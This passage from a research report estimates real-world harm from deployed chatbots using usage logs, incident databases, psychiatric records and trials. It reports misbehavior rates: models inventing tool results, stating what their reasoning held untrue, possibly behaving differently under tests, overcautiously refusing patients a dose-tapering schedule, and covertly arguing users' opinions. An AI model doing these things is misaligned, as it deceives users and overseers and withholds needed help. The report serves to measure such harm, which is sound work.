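With software, an investigator can often find out which of these happened. If the lender kept the applications, the investigator can run each one through the corrected system and list the people whose result changes. An epidemiologist can never do this for Clara. The method works only if the stored records contain everything the system used and the parties agree on what the corrected system should be. The list shows who received a wrong decision, but not who was worse off because of it. Some people on it will have borrowed from another bank on the same terms, while others may have lost a house.

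Chatbots are harder to re-run because their answers are usually partly random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. Suppose the faulty version gives dangerous answers to 3 users in 100 and the corrected version to 2 in 100. The fault adds one dangerous answer per 100 users. But nobody can tell whether it harmed one of those three users, or harmed all three and prevented harm to two others who would have received dangerous answers from the corrected version, because the corrected version has no single fixed answer for each user.

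Victims are easiest to count when the harm could not have happened without the exposure. Greenland and Robins give the example of food poisoning, where the contaminated meal is often a necessary cause, so every case is due to it. The AI equivalent would be several people who ate a poisonous mushroom only because an assistant had told them it was edible. Investigators could count these victims one by one, without a relative risk, which they could not do if the harm were diffuse.

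## Records from deployed AI: usage logs, incident databases and health records

Engineers measured diesel exhaust on the road, and epidemiologists counted deaths among people who breathed polluted air. The nearest AI counterparts to these data are conversations stored by developers, databases of reported incidents, and doctors' notes on their patients. Most published work on these records is about chatbots, and much of it is about mental health, so it is more useful for estimating harm from degraded advice than from biased decisions.

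### Rates of bad behavior in real conversations

A developer can calculate how often a defined fault occurs by checking the replies in a random sample of real conversations. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. An AI grader checked the last reply in each conversation for 20 faults, so the rates are per 100,000 replies, not per user or per conversation.

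The team also wanted to forecast these rates before releasing a model. It took conversations that people had held with an older model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. The share of these replies with a given fault was the forecast. After the release, the team ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model. For GPT-5.4, some of the results per 100,000 replies were:

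| Fault | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.2, the model before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| States as true what its own reasoning treated as untrue | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Presents uncertain information as certain | 339.0 | 246.8 | 244.0 |
| Misstates or invents the results of a tool, such as a web search | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |
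| Encourages harmful emotional dependence | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 |
| Reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.1 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Gives unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 |

The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, but the forecast for the calculator fault was 21 times too low. Overall, they were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. They did better when behavior changed, coming closer than that assumption for eight of the eleven faults whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The team finalized its forecasts before looking at the results, though it had revised the method after GPT-5.4's release.

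The largest errors came from technical differences between the simulation and the real product. Changes in what people asked mattered less. Without those differences in the technology, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could improve the forecasts considerably.

GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results in about 142 more replies per 100,000 than GPT-5.2 did. But replies that asked for needless confirmation instead of doing the task fell from 45 to about 18 per 100,000, so a net figure would have to weigh the harm of the two faults against each other.

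None of the 20 faults is an ordinary mistake. If a model recommends the wrong dose of a drug and its reasoning shows no doubt, the reply does not count as fabrication or concealed uncertainty under OpenAI's definitions. These rates therefore measure several kinds of misbehavior well but miss much of what this report calls degraded advice, including wrong answers that a grader could identify only by knowing the correct ones.

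The sample also leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT's temporary chats, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People may well prefer temporary chats for their most sensitive questions. Outside researchers cannot access the remaining logs. When Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is accurate enough for a rough independent check.

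Real conversations are also harder for a model to recognize as tests, which matters because Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from ordinary use, it labeled at least 98.9% of conversations from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. A model that can recognize a test will not necessarily behave better in it, but using a test it cannot recognize removes that concern.

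Usage logs record what the assistant wrote but seldom what the user did next. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They reported potential rather than actual distortion because most conversations end before any consequence appears. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In a few, users returned to say they regretted sending a message the assistant had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

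Complaints would be a poor substitute for such a study. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. A user may be satisfied with an answer that confirms their suspicions.

### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Researchers could grade more conversations, but this soon becomes too expensive for very rare failures.

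Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, developed a cheaper method that relies on the randomness of AI answers. They put 313 harmful requests, such as one for an email that would trick people into revealing their bank details, to five fairly small models whose internal workings are public. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

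To avoid drawing 10,000 answers, the researchers make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity toward harmful answers. They sample from that version and then correct for having done so. For each harmful answer *x*, they divide the probability *p* that the normal model would produce it by the probability *q* that the unsafe version would. With *k* answers in total, the estimated risk for the request is

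Risk ≈ (1 ÷ *k*) × sum of *p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*) over the harmful answers

Suppose the unsafe version gives 250 harmful answers out of 500, and each one is 5,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the normal model. The normal model's estimated risk of giving a harmful answer is then 250 ÷ 500 ÷ 5,000, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the normal model would probably contain no harmful ones. In the researchers' tests, the method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

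The next step is to extrapolate to requests that nobody has tested. Let *F* be the share of requests whose risk is below some threshold. The chance that at least one of *n* new requests exceeds it is

1 − *F*ⁿ

If 99.9% of requests are below the threshold, the chance that at least one reaches it is 63% for 1,000 new requests and almost 100% for 10,000. To check such predictions, the researchers had another AI model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each. Using 30% of the resulting 7,725 versions, they accurately predicted the risks in the other 70%. But because they divided the versions at random, both groups contained rewordings of the same requests, whereas real users would ask about far more than 309 subjects.

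Rewording one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. A developer who tested only the original wording would conclude that the model was safe on that subject.

The method also requires access to the model's internal workings. Angell and colleagues used an AI judge and tested single replies rather than long conversations. The method suits rare catastrophes better than diffuse harm, because the worst request matters most when one bad answer could kill many people. For small harms to many people, the expected total depends on the average risk multiplied by the number of requests, and ordinary sampling measures that average well unless the failure is very rare.

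### Users in distress

Some of the most widely repeated figures about chatbots and mental health describe users rather than the chatbots' replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though these groups overlap. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the shares were unchanged, about 1.35 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 630,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

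Many people in any large population are in distress, and some of them use ChatGPT, so these numbers do not show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. To estimate harm, researchers would need to know how many of these users would have been in distress without it. The share of users in distress could even rise because distressed people found ChatGPT helpful and used it more.

The shares are also uncertain because the signs are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are in danger. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 900 people correctly and 999 by mistake. Its estimate of the share of users in danger would be almost twice the true figure. OpenAI gives the same warning and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

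The rate of bad replies to distressed users is closer to a measure of harm. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about self-harm, but it did not give the earlier rate. The standard is also partly a matter of opinion, since clinicians judging whether replies were acceptable agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

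### What incident databases can count

Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors sort them. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers news reports and uses AI to classify them. A rising count in either database could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists are paying more attention.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, try to separate these explanations by borrowing from epidemiology. They estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods and compare the ratio:

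Harm per exposure = estimated harm ÷ estimated exposure

In their main example, exposure is the number of conversations in which people in the United States seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Harm is the number of those conversations in which the AI encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, whether or not anyone was injured.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
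| Harm: conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harm per exposure | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Bad conversations rose by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per exposure fell by almost half. The framework classifies this trend as "mitigating", meaning exposure is growing while each use becomes less harmful. Given the uncertainty in the estimates, that classification had a 59% probability. There was a 10% probability that harm per exposure had risen along with exposure, and in the remaining 32% the trend was too unclear to classify.

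The ratio of bad conversations to exposure is just the share of bad replies that the researchers assumed. No source gave the number of bad conversations, so they calculated it by multiplying exposure by that share. They took the share from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, though OpenAI warns that error rates in such tests do not represent ordinary use.

Data from real traffic allow a rough check of the rates of unsafe replies that Mengesha's team assumed for late 2025. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave unsafe help with self-harm in 5.6 of every 100,000 replies, and OpenAI found signs of suicidal thinking in about 50 of every 100,000 messages. If nearly all the unsafe replies answered such messages, about 11% of those messages received one. The two figures cover somewhat different traffic, but 11% is between the 20% the team assumed for August and September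 and the 8% it assumed for the rest of the year. No similar data support the team's figure of 60% for 2024 and the first half of 2025, and the downward trend depends on that figure.

The framework uses recorded incidents only as a lower bound on the true harm. For 2025, the OECD monitor had 77 entries that matched the question about self-harm. Removing duplicates and general articles left three cases, in which four people came to harm.

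For an incident to reach a database, someone must notice the harm, recognize that AI played a part, record it and tell a person who will report it. The people who run the database must then find the report and decide that it fits their definition of an incident. If only half of the remaining cases got through each of these six steps, fewer than 2% would reach the database. Diffuse harm usually goes unnoticed or isn't linked to AI. A borrower turned down because of a biased credit score may never learn that a fairer score would have led to approval, and a patient reassured by a chatbot may not connect a late diagnosis with that conversation. Mengesha and colleagues accordingly put slow, diffuse harm among the kinds least likely to appear in incident databases.

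Even the lower bound can be too high if the database counts things that aren't harms caused by AI. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, each about one suicide. For 2025 it had twelve, with an estimated total of 10,014 to 110,025 instances of harm. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one on harmful chatbot characters across several platforms and one on OpenAI's figures for users with signs of suicidal thinking. Those users were in distress, but no one had shown that ChatGPT had harmed them.

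The OECD monitor's labels can be just as loose. OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Dispense Inaccurate and Potentially Harmful Medical Advice* classifies a group of studies as an "AI Incident", the label for harm that has occurred. The studies found problems in about half of chatbots' answers to health questions, but the entry identifies no injured person. Its AI-generated explanation infers harm from the high error rate and the large number of people who use chatbots for health questions. That inference may be correct, but it is the kind of estimate that incident counts are supposed to help check. The page carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

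### Chatbots in psychiatric records

Health records can show that someone fell ill, which usage logs and incident databases don't do reliably. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the records of the public psychiatric service in the Central Denmark Region for signs that chatbots had harmed patients. The records ran from September 2022, three months before ChatGPT's launch, to June 2025. The search terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty alternative spellings that ChatGPT had suggested.

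The records contained about 10.7 million notes, and 181 of them, on 126 patients, included one of the terms. Two of the researchers read these notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They looked for descriptions of chatbot use that may have contributed to a patient's symptoms, for example by feeding a delusion or mania, helping someone with an eating disorder count calories, or answering questions about suicide methods. They found such descriptions for 38 patients. Delusions were the main problem for 11, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and eating disorders for five.

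The share of people affected depends on the comparison group:

| Group | Number of people | 38 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Residents of the region | About 1.4 million | 0.003% |
| Patients in contact with the service | 53,974 | 0.07% |
| Patients whose notes contained a search term | 126 | 30% |
| Patients who used a chatbot | Unknown | Unknown |

The correct denominator for the study is 53,974, the number of patients whose notes the researchers searched. Reiter's *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* describes the notes as coming from 1.5 million people, which is roughly the population of the whole region. Estimating the risk from chatbots also requires the number of patients who used one. If a fifth of the patients did, the 38 would be about 0.35% of users, and if half did, about 0.14%.

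The true number of patients with such problems could be well above 38. Clinicians did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, so a note exists only if the subject came up and the clinician recorded it. The search would also miss notes that named only another chatbot, such as Gemini or Replika. The records exclude people who never reached the psychiatric service, including anyone whose first crisis was fatal. The increase in mentions over the period could reflect wider chatbot use or more interest among clinicians, as well as more harm.

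Chatbots could also have harmed fewer than 38 patients, because the researchers judged whether the notes were compatible with harm, not whether the chatbot had caused it. A person who is becoming manic may talk to a chatbot all night because of the mania. In UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, the researcher Sarma calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. Olsen and colleagues say the notes are no evidence of a causal effect, because nobody knows how the patients would have fared without chatbots. Østergaard went further in Aarhus University's *New research*, arguing that enough is now known to call chatbot use risky for people with severe mental illness. The study does not measure how large that risk is, though the warning may be sensible medical advice.

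The OECD monitor recorded this study, too, as a single "AI Incident". OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) states that chatbot use directly led to worse mental health, a conclusion the researchers had declined to draw. Counting entries would treat the 38 patients as one incident, while counting the people mentioned in the entry's summary might give 54,000.

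The Danish researchers also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive for their mental health, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness, and 20 who had used them for practical tasks. But they did not measure how much anyone gained or lost, so subtracting 32 from 38 would not give the net harm. Easing one patient's loneliness does not cancel out another patient's psychosis. Doctors also have more reason to record a crisis than a pleasant conversation.

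The American study *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center for patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI, and found 73. Three raters judged that AI use had contributed to the psychosis in 28 of them, usually by amplifying an existing problem. Another 17 had used AI without apparent effect. The other 28 had delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot, so a keyword count without a close reading of the notes would have included people with no known exposure.

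Most of the cases that the Vanderbilt raters attributed partly to AI came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. The timing is weak evidence that GPT-4o contributed to these cases, because more than half of the study period fell after the release and chatbot use was growing throughout.

### From a bad reply to a patient

The logs show how often a model gives a bad reply, and developers could also report how many people receive one. At GPT-5.4's measured rate, about 52,000 of every billion replies would reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. The logs don't show how many of these replies would lead to a hospital admission. There would be 520 admissions if one in 100 did, but probably none or one if the rate were one in 100,000.

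Health records contain admissions but not the number of patients who received bad replies from an AI. Incident databases can show that a kind of harm has occurred and how it happened, which helps researchers decide what to look for in usage logs and health records, but they don't show how often it happens.

Two projects could supply some of the missing data. Morrin's planned study, *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users*, would use anonymized records to estimate how often psychiatric patients use chatbots and which patients do so. The UCSF researchers are working with Stanford University to study patients' chat logs, which would put the chatbot's replies and the patient's illness in the same record and let researchers see whether the delusion or the heavy chatbot use came first. Even so, a patient whose delusion grew after a bad reply might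 have become just as ill without it. Ruling that out requires comparing such patients with similar people who received better replies or none.

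## Experiments on bad AI advice

Experiments can supply part of the missing evidence on whether bad replies cause illness, because researchers decide who receives which advice. Most experiments cover only one step between a wrong answer and an injury, so an estimate of harm has to combine results from different people and often different AI models.

### Wrong answers about emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a ChatGPT feature for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing how well it handled triage, or judging how urgently someone needs care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each with one version that gave only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood tests. They also varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends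 or family had played down the symptoms, and whether something like a lack of insurance made care harder to get. This produced 16 variants of each of the 60 texts, for a total of 960 answers.

Each answer had to name one of four levels of urgency. For half of the answers, the doctors who set the standard accepted only one level:

| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
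|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 answers, or 51.6%. Some press accounts round this to 52%, but others give 48%, which is the share it got right. The paper's abstract puts the 48% next to the word "failures", which probably caused the confusion. For the other 480 answers, the doctors accepted either of two neighboring triage levels, and only three answers fell below both.

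The 64 emergency answers cover just two illnesses. The paper's supplement shows that 28 of the 33 mistakes concerned an asthma attack and five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin. Since the 16 variants of each text are nearly identical, the 64 answers are closer to four independent observations than to 64, much as 17 road measurements from two Volkswagens were weaker evidence than measurements from 17 cars would have been. The team also tested stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. The error rate is 52% for the first two illnesses and 17% for all six. Neither figure estimates the error rate in real emergencies, because the researchers chose the cases instead of sampling what people ask.

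Some of the failures would be hard for any user to notice. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers when a 27-year-old mentioned thoughts of taking a lot of pills, but in none when the same message included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

According to Medical Economics, OpenAI replied that it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for judging a single message. The test had required the chatbot to pick a letter from A to D even if it would normally ask for more information.

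To find out how much this format mattered, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 texts to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the four emergency texts, the share of answers below the emergency level depended heavily on how the researchers asked:

| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
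|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with the original instructions | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |

In the rewritten free-text condition, every answer that fell short of the emergency level was only one level below it. For the patient with ketoacidosis symptoms, the models typically advised checking blood sugar and ketones immediately, seeing someone that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The AI graders scored that advice as "within 24 to 48 hours", though a doctor who reviewed a sample considered such answers safe. The doctor also disagreed that the asthma case had to count as an emergency.

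The format can distort results in the other direction too. Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote an asthma case for which GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could write freely. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself. For a fair comparison with their 17%, they point to ChatGPT Health's answers on the basic variant of the four emergency texts, where it got one wrong. They concede that each format produced new answers, so they cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring.

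Newer models do better, but their results are still uneven. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a comparison on breathing problems, found under-triage in 8% of high-risk answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 16% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% from Grok 4.1. Each model gave only 50 such answers, so one more mistake would raise its rate by two percentage points.

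Advice that is too urgent can also do harm. ChatGPT Health told most people with harmless complaints to see a doctor, though it sent none of them to the emergency department. *CARE-Bench* (2026), another triage test, points out that unnecessary urgent visits add to crowding, which can delay care for other patients. An estimate that counts only missed emergencies leaves out the harm to those patients.

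### Advice that leaves something out

An answer can contain no false statements and still do harm by leaving out something the user needs. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models for this harm by omission on 60 scenarios. In one scenario, a person has taken a high dose of the sedative alprazolam for three years. Their psychiatrist has retired, a new one has no appointment for six weeks, and the pills will run out in ten days. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures.

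In all five graded answers to the patient, Claude Opus refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose. It did warn against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. When a psychiatrist asked about such a patient, Opus gave a schedule all five times.

Gringras made 22 such pairs. Across five models, omission harm averaged 0.38 points higher in the patient's version, on a scale from 0 to 4. The models were also about 13 percentage points less likely to give patients the steps that were medically necessary but likely to trigger their safety training. There was no clear gap for other steps.

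Unlike most tests of advice, this design includes a reference level. The answer given to the psychiatrist shows what the system can do, as the clean mode did for the Volkswagens. The comparison is harder to interpret than it was for the cars because the two messages differ in wording and detail as well as in sender. A psychiatrist can also supervise a patient who is reducing the dose, so some of the gap may be justified. Even in the benchmark's own reference answer, ten days is too short for a safe full withdrawal.

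The size of the gap also depends on the grader. Claude Opus 4.6 did the main grading, including of its own answers. With Gemini 3 Flash as the second grader, the average gap was 0.22 instead of 0.38, and the gap for Opus was only 0.06. Gemini found no harm by omission in 477 of the 551 answers where Opus had found some. Gringras attributes this to a scoring rule that treats a refusal leniently if it refers the user to help.

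None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use, because Gringras kept only scenarios that had made at least four models overly cautious in pilot tests, apart from a few controls. The benchmark shows that a count of wrong statements would miss some of the harm, but it doesn't measure how much.

### Whether people act on the advice

The best evidence on what people do with a chatbot's answers comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial led by the University of Oxford. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten medical scenarios. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from treating themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would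 normally use at home. Most of the last group chose a search engine or a trusted website.

When given the full scenario directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. These people were no better than the control group at choosing a level of care, and worse at naming relevant conditions.

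In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something important. Across all conversations, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, and many users then left that condition out of their final answer. When two people described symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

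An error rate measured with complete, well-written cases may therefore underestimate the rate for real users. Replacing the participants with AI-simulated patients did not solve the problem. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57% of the time, and their results only weakly predicted those of real people.

The trial has two weaknesses as a guide to current harm. Nobody in it was ill, and someone with real chest pain may describe it more carefully, or may panic. The data also come from August to October 2024, so the models are more than two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher when tested alone, but they consider it unclear whether people using them will do better.

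An estimate of harm also needs the share of people who change a correct decision because of wrong advice. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* by asking 600 people in Germany to judge a case before and after seeing a computer's answer. ChatGPT's answers left accuracy almost unchanged, at 54.8% before and 54.2% after. Answers from Ada, a dedicated symptom checker, raised it from 53.2% to 64.5%.

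Of the 29 people who first judged correctly and then saw wrong advice from Ada, 21 kept their judgment and eight (28%) switched. With so few people, the true share who switch could easily be anywhere from about 15% to 46%. People also resisted good advice. Only 37% switched to the right answer after seeing it.

People can also like advice without following it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), researchers asked people how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to charity. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person, and the rest didn't discuss it. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they chose to give. Donating money is quite different from deciding what to do about chest pain, so this result is only a reason not to use satisfaction with advice as a measure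 of its influence.

### Trials with real patients

The largest of these trials, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned about half of 103 clinical officers in Kenya to get advice from an AI assistant. Clinical officers are health workers who treat patients after a three-year diploma. They saw 9,691 patients at 16 clinics, and experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

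The failure rate was 2.2% among patients whose officer had the assistant and 2.0% among the others. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the 95% range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the assistant and 24 saw one without it.

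Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the assistant was safe and that any benefit is probably modest. Their result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. One more per 1,000 would hardly matter to a single clinic, but across ten million patients it would mean 10,000 additional failures, and a trial of this size cannot exclude that. They mention a calculation that detecting modest differences in rare events, such as deaths, would take more than 100,000 patients.

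The trial also shows how a professional can filter bad advice, a check that a patient alone with a chatbot doesn't have. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the assistant had raised its most serious warning, and rated its advice as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

Trials that gave patients chatbots have measured other outcomes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* randomized 2,069 patients and found that those who talked to a chatbot first needed shorter consultations with the specialist. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, had 802 Americans prepare for a doctor's visit with a chatbot, and left the effect on their health to future studies. In both trials the patients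 were preparing to see a doctor, who could correct the chatbot's mistakes. An estimate of the harm from degraded advice depends most on people who stay at home instead of seeing a doctor.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

All of these experiments on advice tested a single decision or a short course of treatment, while people may use the same assistant for years. Measuring the effect of a single strong dose and multiplying it can give a badly wrong estimate of the effect of long use, as an experiment on political opinion shows.

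In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

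The eight-week result implies that a hidden slant would change about one million minds among 100 million users. Extrapolating from the open conversation alone would give 21 million. Adding up the effects of repeated conversations would be even less accurate, because five conversations at 21 points each would move opinion by 105 points, which is impossible.

The doses differ in kind as well as in size. A person in an openly persuasive conversation hears arguments about the policy throughout. The covert chatbot could argue for the policy only when the subject came up, and the user was probably trying to get something else done. The result therefore depends on both how often the subject came up and how persuasive each exchange was. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into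 such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise contrasts strong effects in studies with a lack of evidence for them in the wider world.

Air pollution researchers have less trouble here because the cohorts they rely on breathed ordinary city air for years, so they extrapolate to a smaller amount of a similar exposure. Estimating harm from AI based on one intense session would mean extrapolating to a different kind of experience.

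The persuasion result does not show that hidden errors in health advice are harmless. People who ask about a symptom raise the subject themselves, want an answer and often have no firm view to defend. A one-point effect could also matter across a large population, although an effect that small could be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that researchers should measure the exposure they want to know about, at the strength and frequency people actually encounter.

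### An estimate with invented numbers

The steps from a wrong answer to an injury can be written as a product, like the one for diesel exhaust:

Extra injuries = consultations × share that are urgent × excess error rate × share who follow the advice × added risk from delay

Here the excess error rate is the share of urgent cases in which the assistant wrongly tells the user to wait, over and above what the developer's stated standard allows. All the numbers below are invented:

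| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations about symptoms | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Share that are urgent | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Excess error rate | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Share who follow the advice | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Added risk of serious injury from delay | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
| *Extra serious injuries* | 30 | 480 | 2,430 |

In the middle column, two million consultations are urgent. The assistant wrongly tells 120,000 of these users to wait, 48,000 of them do, and 480 suffer a serious injury as a result. For four of the inputs, the high value is three times the low one, so the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3).

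A threefold range does not overstate the uncertainty. Changing only the question format raised the error rate on the four emergency texts from 17% to 50%, and the share of people who gave up a correct judgment could be between 15% and 46%. The excess could be even less certain, as it was for the diesel cars.

The four inputs are unlikely to all lie at the same extreme. If each threefold range is a 95% range and the four errors are independent, a simulation like Chossière's would give a roughly ninefold combined range, from about 90 to 810 injuries. But that calculation treats the ranges as known, and there is little evidence for setting a range for the added risk from delay. Researchers cannot ethically tell people with real emergencies to stay at home, so they would have to take the figure from medical studies of patients who happened to get treatment late, where confounding is likely.

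This last input replaces the concentration-response function, but it varies by condition, since a day's delay can be fatal after a stroke and harmless with a sprained ankle. Gringras gave each scenario a weight, such as 4 for most emergencies and 2.5 for planning end-of-life care, but these weights are based on a doctor's judgment rather than observed injuries.

An estimate based on averages can therefore be wrong even when the averages are correct. Suppose half of the urgent cases are illnesses for which delay adds a 2% risk of serious injury, and delay adds no risk for the rest. The average added risk is 1%, as in the middle column. If the assistant's excess error rate is 10% for the dangerous half and 2% for the other, the average excess error rate is still 6%, but the number of injuries is 800 instead of 480. If the two error rates are swapped, the number is 160. ChatGPT Health's results,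 with no missed strokes and many missed asthma attacks, suggest that errors cluster by illness. A useful estimate would need separate error rates and risks for each major illness.

### What users would have done otherwise

The estimate of 480 injuries compares the assistant with its developer's standard. Whether people would be better off without the assistant depends on what they would have done instead, which would vary by user.

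Suppose that 120 of every 1,000 people with urgent symptoms wrongly wait after consulting the assistant, including the 24 who do so because it falls short of the standard. Without it, some would have called a nurse, some would have searched the web and some would have relied on their own judgment. The table, again with invented numbers, shows two possible mixtures:

| Without the assistant | Wrongly wait, per 1,000 | Mixture A | Mixture B |
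|---|---|---|---|
| Call a nurse | 80 | 60% of users | 50% of users |
| Search the web | 120 | 20% | 20% |
| Rely on own judgment | 200 | 20% | 30% |
| *Average who wrongly wait, per 1,000* | | 112 | 124 |
| *Net effect of the assistant* | | 160 more serious injuries | 80 fewer |

The assistant gives identical answers in both columns, but it changes from harmful to beneficial when one user in ten is moved from the group that would otherwise have asked the nurse to the group that would have relied on their own judgment.

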